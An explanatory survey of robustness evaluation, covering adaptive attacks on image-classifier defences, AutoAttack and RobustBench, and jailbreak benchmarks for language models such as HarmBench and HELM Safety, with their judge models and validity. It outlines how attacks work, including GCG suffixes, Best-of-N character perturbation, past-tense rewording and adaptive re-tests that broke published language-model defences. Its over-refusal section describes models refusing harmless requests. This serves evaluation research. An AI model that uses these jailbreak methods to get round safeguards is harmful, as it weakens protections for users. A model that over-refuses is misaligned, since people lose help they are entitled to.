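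One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which units are active and make the loss jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than adversarial training would have achieved without the defence.

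One defence took the exponential of a number and then its logarithm, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the computed gradients unstable. Removing that step was enough to break the defence. Another defence relied on random samples and mislabelled unaltered test pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same picture until it was mislabelled. Its paper contained a warning sign, because attacks that could change every MNIST pixel by 0.5, enough to turn any digit grey, had not reduced its accuracy to zero.

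None of this required new techniques. Testers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out what the new defence changed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this happened partly because attack papers usually present the successful attack without explaining how the researchers found it.

### AutoAttack

If every defence needs its own attack, scores from different papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks on image classifiers. It needs no tuning, so the tester cannot choose a bad step size, either accidentally or deliberately.

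Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or progress has stalled, they halve the step size and continue from the image with the highest loss so far.

These two attacks use different losses because cross-entropy can mask gradients by itself. Suppose a network choosing between two labels scores the correct one 5 higher, which gives it a probability of about 99.3%. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes none of its labels, but the lead grows to 500, the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein added a loss that divides the lead by the spread among the highest scores, so multiplying the scores this way doesn't change the loss. On one CIFAR-10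 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, accuracy fell to 79.7% under the attack with cross-entropy and to 41.2% under the attack with the new loss.

The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's predicted label, and Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's output scores. An image counts as a failure for the network if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

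Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, where its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For one MNIST defence, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Since AutoAttack found these drops without adapting to any of the defences, many of the original tests must have been poor.

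Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as the minimal test for a new defence, and later work supports their caution. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that builds an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more pictures that fooled the model than AutoAttack did, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. These results suggest that much of the work can be automated, though people still have to supply the parts.

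### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers, with AutoAttack as the standard test. The leaderboard fixes the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker has full knowledge of the network. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 or, in a separate ranking, make a change with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 0.5. On ImageNet, the limit is 4 steps per colour value.

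To enter, a network must have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same answer every time it receives the same picture, and run no optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude the kinds of defence that had most often led standard attacks to overestimate robustness. They may also exclude a good defence, but the organisers accept that possible bias in return for scores they can trust. Entrants must have a public paper and share the trained network so that the organisers can test it themselves. An entry without the network can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

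Anyone may also submit the result of a stronger adaptive attack on a listed network. The leaderboard then shows the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score and ranks by the lower figure. The software automates one of the sanity checks above by raising a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning because of another k-Winners-Take-All network. Its paper had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack gave 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once lowered the figure to 7.4%.

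By April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at RobustBench for the limit of 8 steps showed the following progress:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best from 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best from 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
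| Best from 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The improvement of nearly 30 points is probably real, because the early and recent networks faced the same four attacks. Most of the gain came by 2020, and no entry from after 2024 had taken the lead. The top network still uses adversarial training, with 300 million additional synthetic images, and an attacker can still fool it on about a fifth of the pictures.

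Adversarial training seems to reduce ordinary accuracy much less than it did in 2017, though an ordinarily trained network given equal resources might also have done better than 94.8%. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists the loss of accuracy among the weaknesses of adversarial training, along with poor scaling to larger models and a failure to carry over to other threat models.

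The leaderboard also shows why the route for adaptive attacks matters. Some entrants take a network that already has adversarial training and add a component to it. Three such entries had these robust accuracies:

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top network from 2024 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
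| MeanSparse, on the top network from 2023 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block, on the top network from 2021 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

All three cases show a gain under AutoAttack alone and a loss under stronger attacks. In the third case, the stronger attack reused adversarial images made for the original network. The original networks may not have faced equally strong attacks, so the size and existence of the losses are uncertain, but the gains have disappeared.

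### The objection that the attacks are easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the standard setting is unrealistically strong. They attacked networks trained in the ordinary way and tried to detect the altered images with a simple detector. It applies a Fourier transform, which measures how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains, and passes the result to a standard classifier.

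On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every picture, but the best version of this detector caught every altered one. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, look for the smallest change that fools the network. They also succeeded every time, and the detector missed 53% of the pictures altered by DeepFool and 43% of those altered by Carlini–Wagner. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack would rarely succeed against a system with even a simple filter, and that such a harsh benchmark may hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

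They also doubt that results on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, carry over to larger pictures. When ImageNet photographs were shrunk to 32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of those altered by AutoAttack, and at 64 pixels it missed 4%. However, it seems to have raised many false alarms. Assuming equal numbers of altered and unaltered photographs, its reported F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms, imply that it flagged roughly 34% of the unaltered ones at 32 pixels and 39% at 64. A version that reads the network's internal activations made almost no errors of either kind, so the attacks were detectable, though not from the picture alone without too many false alarms.

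The main reply is that AutoAttack is designed to find out whether any picture within the limit fools the classifier, not to avoid detection. Such a picture counts even if a filter would catch it. Adding a detector creates a new defence, which needs its own adaptive test in which the attacker tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. Lorenz and colleagues did not adapt their attacks in this way.

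Detectors have done badly in such tests. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks by checking how much random noise changed the network's scores. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence, or that are abnormally close to the point where its answer would change. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until the network's scores matched those for an ordinary picture of another class, and made sure the match held under noise. The network misclassified every altered picture, and the detector caught none of them. Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten other detection methods in 2017, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes.

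The doubt about resolution is harder to dismiss. Easier detection at 64 pixels does not show that the ranking of defences would change with resolution, but there was little evidence either way, because an early version of RobustBench listed 63 networks for CIFAR-10 under the per-value limit and only 6 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues themselves say that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

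### Fixed lists of old attacks

Research on language models has repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks and fully or substantially defeated all of them, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

The original evaluations of such defences often reused a fixed set of attacks that had worked on earlier models. This doesn't test robustness, because the designer of a defence can study the attacks or train on them in advance, whereas a real attacker responds to the finished defence. Failing against the set is good evidence that a defence is weak, but passing shows only that those attacks no longer work. AutoAttack is a much better test because it searches for new adversarial images against each network. But its four search procedures are also fixed, and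 the improvement they measured for MeanSparse disappeared under an adapted attack.

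## Benchmarks of harmful requests for language models

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or bomb-making instructions. To test this training, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and count how often it complies. Unlike a labelled image, a harmful request has no single correct answer to compare the response with, so the benchmark's makers have to decide what is harmful and how to recognise a harmful response.

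### Writing the requests

By early 2024, papers on automated attacks against language models had used at least nine different test setups, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) offered a common setup. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 harmful "behaviours" by hand, meaning things most reasonable people would not want a public chatbot to do.

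Each behaviour belongs to one of seven semantic categories, which describe the harm: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. It also belongs to one of four functional categories, which describe the form of the request:

| Functional category | Behaviours | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
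| Standard | 200 | A harmful request that needs no further information |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected text |
| Contextual | 100 | A request with a text it refers to, such as a voter's profile and a request for an email telling her that an election was rigged |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request with an image, such as a photograph of a lock and a question about how to pick it |

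The researchers who built HarmBench removed or changed requests that many people would make for good reasons. Instructions for inserting custom DNA into a virus, for example, would help far more students and scientists than attackers. They also wanted a chatbot to be more useful than a search engine for a good share of the requests. One researcher searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three datasets, and found them for about half of the requests from the two older datasets and for none of HarmBench's contextual requests.

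HarmBench excludes ambiguous requests, which makes scoring cleaner. But its scores are therefore little evidence of how a model handles requests that could be innocent, such as those from an attacker posing as a student.

### Counting successes

Many users try to get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse. HarmBench therefore tests attack methods as well as plain requests. For a behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ writes $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The model $f$ answers each with up to $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and a classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The attack success rate is

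$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),y\big).$$

If an attack writes five prompts for a behaviour and two of them work, the rate is 40%.

Small choices in this formula matter a lot. Earlier papers used different values of $T$ and often scored responses by searching for set phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing $T$ alone could change the success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512. They also had the model always choose the most probable next token, which gives one response per prompt. This saves computation, but ordinary users usually get responses with some randomness and can try again.

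Benchmark designers also choose what counts as success. In HarmBench, a response counts if it is a clear attempt to do what the prompt asked, even if the attempt fails. A program for secretly recording keystrokes counts even if its code is wrong. This rule separates whether a model refuses from how capable it is, which makes sense for measuring the tendency to refuse but less sense for measuring danger, since a bomb recipe that cannot work is less dangerous than one that can. Copyright behaviours follow a stricter rule, because the response must contain the protected text. The largest models did worse on these behaviours, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce the text even when they attempted to.

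For everything except copyright, the classifier is a judge model, a language model that scores the outputs of the system under test. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B as the judge. They checked it on responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, on harmless paragraphs, and on harmful responses to a different request. Many classifiers from earlier papers failed these simple checks.

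The first tests covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. No attack worked well on every model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. The researchers also trained a model against GCG, an attack that searches for odd-looking text to add to a request. GCG succeeded against this model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped less against attacks that work differently, such as those in which a second language model rewrites the request. Image classifiers trained to resist one set of changes to images were likewise less resistant to changes outside that set.

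### Five datasets and one mean

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined HarmBench with four other datasets and ran 24 models on all of them:

| Dataset | Size at launch | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 | Multiple-choice questions that invite a social stereotype |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Short, plainly harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 321 | Harmful requests |
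| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 | Attempts by testers to draw out harmful behaviour |
| XSTest | 450 | Unsafe requests, and safe ones that sound unsafe |

BBQ's questions have correct answers, so responses can be scored by exact match. For the other four datasets, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each rate every response, and the score is the average of their ratings. Each dataset's score is then rescaled to between 0 and 1, where higher is safer, and the overall score is the mean of the five.

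The mean gives each of the five datasets equal weight, so the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests count as much as the 38,961 in AnthropicRedTeam. The mean also falls only slightly when a model does much worse on one dataset. When Kaiyom and colleagues used versions of the HarmBench prompts with text added by a GCG attack, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.898 to 0.602. A drop of that size in one dataset lowers the mean by only 0.06.

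The attack also changed the order of the models, even though it used a fixed set of prompts and was not adapted to each model. Among the nine models compared, GPT-4 Turbo fell from third to sixth, while GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. So a ranking on plain requests is a poor guide to which model will best resist a deliberate attack. Kaiyom and colleagues themselves say that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe.

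By mid-2026, most benchmarks in the suite could no longer distinguish between the models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), a psychometric audit, reports average pass rates of 92% to 94% on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the unsafe part of XSTest. The pass rate on HarmBench was lower, at 67%, under a rule that required a perfect rating from both judges. HELM, the software framework behind the leaderboard, entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

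### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench. Over-refusal tests penalize this behavior by including harmless requests that a crude safety filter might reject. For example, XSTest includes a question about how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a program.

Including harmless requests in a test can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 3 of the harmless ones. Model A scores better on the harmful requests alone, but most companies would rather deploy B unless its three extra failures are very serious.

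These tests depend on how their makers separate harmful requests from safe ones. In HELM Safety's example of a harmful XSTest request, someone says they have lost the keys to their truck and want to start it without them. This request could come from the owner or a thief. Over-refusal has little influence on the HELM Safety mean, since the safe requests are only part of one of the five datasets.

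### What image benchmarks had

Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on language models had lost much of what made image robustness measurable:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Success of an attack | The label is wrong | Somebody judges the response harmful, and people may disagree |
| Changes allowed | Those within a norm limit | Any text |
| Automatic attacks | Generally break any undefended model | Often fail even against undefended models |
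| Access to the model | Usually open | Often proprietary |

Testers of image classifiers can check an attack by removing the limit on how much it may change the image, since an attack that still fails must be weak. Attacks on language models have no such limit and still often fail, so a failed attack doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. Results on closed models are even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers found that attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones, and some companies soon updated their models to resist them. Outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a filter for those particular attacks.

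The choice of harms in a benchmark can make its robustness scores misleading. Some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. Such a model will score lower on robustness if the benchmark includes copyright, even though it behaves the same way with or without an attack.

As a remedy, Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with exact answers. A dataset could consist only of instructions to use slurs, which a computer can detect without a judge model. Or researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden trigger. Success is then obvious, and the researchers know that a successful prompt exists, so an attack that fails to get the key must be too weak. Schwinn and colleagues also want more work on open models, shared leaderboards, and access to fixed versions of proprietary models for guaranteed periods.

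Schwinn and colleagues concede that their remedy could widen the gap between research and real threats. People, not automatic search, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was once enough to get past most leading models. Deployed chatbots also have filters on their inputs and outputs, which a test of the model alone does not cover. The remedy seems right for comparing attack algorithms but much less useful for deciding whether to release a chatbot, because a model that guards a key well may still explain how to make a nerve agent. They present it as a complement to broader testing.

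They expected that outsiders would seldom re-test published defences, because re-testing takes far more resources than it did with images. That now looks too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues published a re-test of twelve defences later that year, although one study doesn't make re-testing routine.

Schwinn and colleagues also promised to revisit their arguments after a year or more, but that retrospective does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a team that includes Schwinn, does examine one of the original concerns, the reliability of judge models.

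### Judges and annotators

A judge can flag harmless responses or miss harmful ones. Its precision is the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. Its recall is the share of responses people consider harmful that it flags. The attack success rate it reports is therefore

$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured the precision and recall of automated judges on 596 responses that people had labelled for HarmBench. HarmBench's own classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

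Suppose half of the responses are truly harmful and the judges keep the same precision and recall. For the same responses, the classifier would report a success rate of 58%, the chat model with the highest recall 35% to 40%, and the one with the lowest 3% to 4%. The evidence is a preprint by one researcher at a company, but the differences are too large for small errors to explain. Readers can't compare results from two papers that use different judges unless they know how each judge behaves.

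"A Coin Flip for Safety" tested judges on the responses that attacks produce. It used 100 HarmBench requests, four open models and five kinds of attack, including plain requests. A judge called StrongREJECT assessed every response, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. Of the rated responses, 1,437 were harmful, or about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless).

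Four other judges then scored a selection of responses, half of them harmful, and on average did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for classifying a response as harmful did not help, and neither did combining judges, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

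The comparison with a coin flip is based on unusually hard cases, because StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set as harmful. A judge would do much better on all the responses, most of which are plain refusals. But errors on flagged responses matter most, because those responses make up an attack's reported successes.

A judge's errors matter more when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N randomly alters the characters in a request, collects many responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. If the errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless responses 63% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always. The researchers allowed Best-of-N up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate,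 but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

That correction is rough, because a request may have several flagged responses and only one needs to be harmful. The researchers recommend collecting more than one flagged response per request. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten would include at least one harmful response 92% of the time. Mistakes about the same request are probably related, so more than ten may be needed.

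Models used as judges can also refuse to score a response. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of DBRX Instruct's HarmBench responses, it scored only 73% of them. DBRX often complied with harmful requests, and the unscored responses were probably among the most harmful, so leaving them out would have made DBRX look safer. This is one reason the team chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges. The HELM Safety release that Stewart and colleagues examined in June 2026 still used these two judges, which keeps scores comparable over time but means that models from 2024 are grading models from 2026.

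People who follow a written rule seem to agree with each other fairly well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers checked 90 of the labels they had paid for and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also reports 95% agreement, among three experts who labelled 100 pairs of prompts and responses. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' majority vote 88% of the time, and those of several open judges matched it about 80%. Those judges are old now, and both human samples are small.

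High agreement also doesn't settle whose rule to use. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that demographic groups systematically disagree about how harmful the same scenario is, and argue that a benchmark should report this disagreement as information, which a majority vote discards.

Dropping the requests that judges find hard can make labels more accurate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, keeping the 41 requests on which judges were most reliable raised their average accuracy, but only to 70%. The shorter list also omits the harms that are hardest to recognise.

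### From refusal rates to exposure

HarmBench and HELM Safety are typical of the field. Yu and colleagues coded the 210 safety benchmarks in their review by hand, and they describe the counts as indicative:

| Characteristic | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 (81%) |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail proportions | 166 (79%) |
| Tests isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 (68%) |
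| Says which risks it does not cover | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Gives a principled justification for its levels | 14 (7%) |

Another 33 benchmarks are meant to find new examples of risks that researchers already expect, such as new kinds of jailbreak. Only two are meant to find failures that nobody had foreseen. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, 22 have no principled justification for their grades, which are based on the authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or are not explained.

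A refusal rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose to include this:

$$\text{exposure}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

Prevalence is the share of real messages that contain a request of the given kind. They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and take the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Two of the results in their main table do not follow from its inputs:

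| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Result from the printed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

In the paper's appendix, the refusal rate is 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, which gives exposures of 1.2 × 10⁻³ and 1.15 × 10⁻², respectively. The mismatch arises because the main table swaps the refusal rates and exposures between the two rows, but not the prevalences. The error matters because the main text gives violence the larger exposure, whereas the appendix's figures imply about 11,500 sexual responses and 1,200 violent or extremist ones per million messages.

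The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, that every response other than a refusal is harmful, and that WildChat's users resemble those of the system in question. It also leaves out severity. If a violent or extremist response does more than about ten times as much harm as a sexual one, the violent and extremist responses become the larger problem again. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that doubling the failures on extremist requests might more than double the harm.

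A second example includes severity. It estimates what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users by multiplying five numbers: a failure rate of 0.6% for GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench, a 1% share of messages that use known jailbreaks, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a legal claim, 3.65 million messages a year, and $31,591 per award. The product is about $14,000 a year, which is then rounded to the nearest power of ten. The 1% includes jailbreaks unrelated to copyright, and $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than their average. The estimate is meant only as an illustration, but a reader who disputes it can identify which of the five numbers they disagree with.

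Multiplying by exposure also changes what a comparison between models means. In a small benchmark by Yu and colleagues on the mental health of American teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time in conversations about suicide attempts. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed a platform share of 59% for it and 3% for Claude. A health authority deciding which company to call first would want the burden estimate, while a parent choosing between the two chatbots would want the rate of inadequate responses.

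## Whether safety scores measure safety

A refusal rate or a bias score supports a claim about safety only if it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is meant to measure. Researchers assess this by looking at how scores relate to each other, because no instrument measures honesty or fairness in a model directly.

### Three tests of construct validity

Suppose a psychologist writes a new anxiety questionnaire. People who score high on it should also get high anxiety ratings from a clinician, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the questionnaire should be less closely related to scores on a vocabulary test, and this is called discriminant validity. If the questionnaire scores tracked vocabulary as closely as they tracked the clinician's ratings, the questionnaire might be measuring how well people understood the questions.

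Another test is whether a single attribute can explain the results within one benchmark. If it can, a model's level of that attribute and the difficulty of each question should account for which questions the model passes. If one model refuses nearly every request for malware but complies with nearly every request for harassment, and another model does the reverse, no single scale of willingness to refuse can explain both, so the benchmark probably measures at least two things.

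Scores can also agree because they share a method. Two questionnaires may give similar results just because some people tick "strongly agree" whatever the question. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed measuring each of several attributes by several methods. If scores that share a method agree more than scores that share an attribute, the method probably explains much of the agreement.

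*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a small difference between two models is due to chance.

### A score for general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a form of the discriminant test. They asked whether safety benchmarks rank models differently from tests of general ability:

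1. They made a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and so on.
2. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that all the benchmarks were on the same scale.
3. They found the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
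4. They used each model's value on it as its capabilities score, and correlated that score with each safety benchmark.

Write $B_{ij}$ for the rescaled result of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ for the weight of that benchmark, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The capabilities score is then

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j.$$

If all 12 weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so they differed mostly in their general level across the 12 benchmarks.

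For the last step the researchers used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models. Here are four of their models with the ranks from an invented safety benchmark:

| Model | Capabilities score | Capability rank | Safety rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.58 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
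| Llama 2 7B | −1.86 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With $n$ models, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of model $i$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8.$$

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Four models are far too few for a conclusion, because 4 of the 24 possible orders give 0.8 or more, so a benchmark unrelated to capability would reach 0.8 one time in six. With 26 independent models, such a high correlation would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but these models weren't fully independent, since eight of them were different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

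### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

Ren and colleagues first turned every safety metric so that a higher score meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low. Some of their results for chat models were:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
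|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Giving the answer that the text supports | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
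| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting the attacks | −0.28 |
| BBQ, questions with too little information | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology questions | Failing questions about hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The amount of computation used in training gave similar results where the researchers could estimate it. For example, its correlation with TruthfulQA scores was 0.83.

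ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy questions test what it tends to do. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS but did not behave better on the other two tests. The researchers offer this as a possible pattern, but they advise measuring each new benchmark's correlation with capability instead of guessing it.

Robustness benchmarks also differed in how closely they tracked ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Scores on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of photographs that earlier image classifiers got wrong, had a correlation of 0.98 with it. For robustness to projected gradient descent, which searches for new changes to an image that fool each classifier, the correlation was −0.42. A fixed set of examples that fooled old models can apparently become just a harder test of ordinary accuracy for new ones.

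Even when the questions stay the same, the choice of metric can decide what a score measures. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where it states a confidence of 70%. One common metric, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence $c$ and is right on a share $p$ of the questions, a simple version of it is

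$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p).$$

For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score is the sum of its calibration error and a term that depends only on accuracy. A model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that always states 99% and is right 90% of the time scores about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The second model gets the better (lower) score, although only the first is perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, compared with 0.20 for a metric based on calibration error alone. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

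### The charge of safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce that it had made the model safer. Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of something like this, because it reported results on BBQ questions that give enough information to answer them as a safety metric. BBQ includes those questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues also blame safetywashing on the habit of counting anything from a safety team as safety research, and on the wish to appeal to funders.

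A property can matter for safety and still improve as models become more capable. A chatbot that can identify dangerous combinations of medicines is safer for its users, and more training data will probably give it this ability, whether or not the training is considered safety research.

Ren and colleagues accept this. They answer that if a property improves with capability, more capable models will probably have it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow. Developers should claim progress on safety only when they have improved it by more than general capability gains would. Overall risk may also rise while safety scores that track capability improve, because more capable models know more that would help someone build a weapon. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Ren and colleagues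 ask safety researchers to prioritise metrics that are not highly correlated with scale.

This is a good answer to where research effort should go, but it doesn't show that the correlated benchmarks are invalid. If ETHICS measured moral knowledge perfectly and larger models had more of it, the correlation would be just as high. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as the researchers acknowledge, since a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero.

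WMDP scores are tied to capability at least as closely as ETHICS scores, but in the opposite direction. The researchers do not consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, because making a model more capable will normally lower its score. Their analysis is therefore best read as a test of whether developers can raise a safety score just by scaling up.

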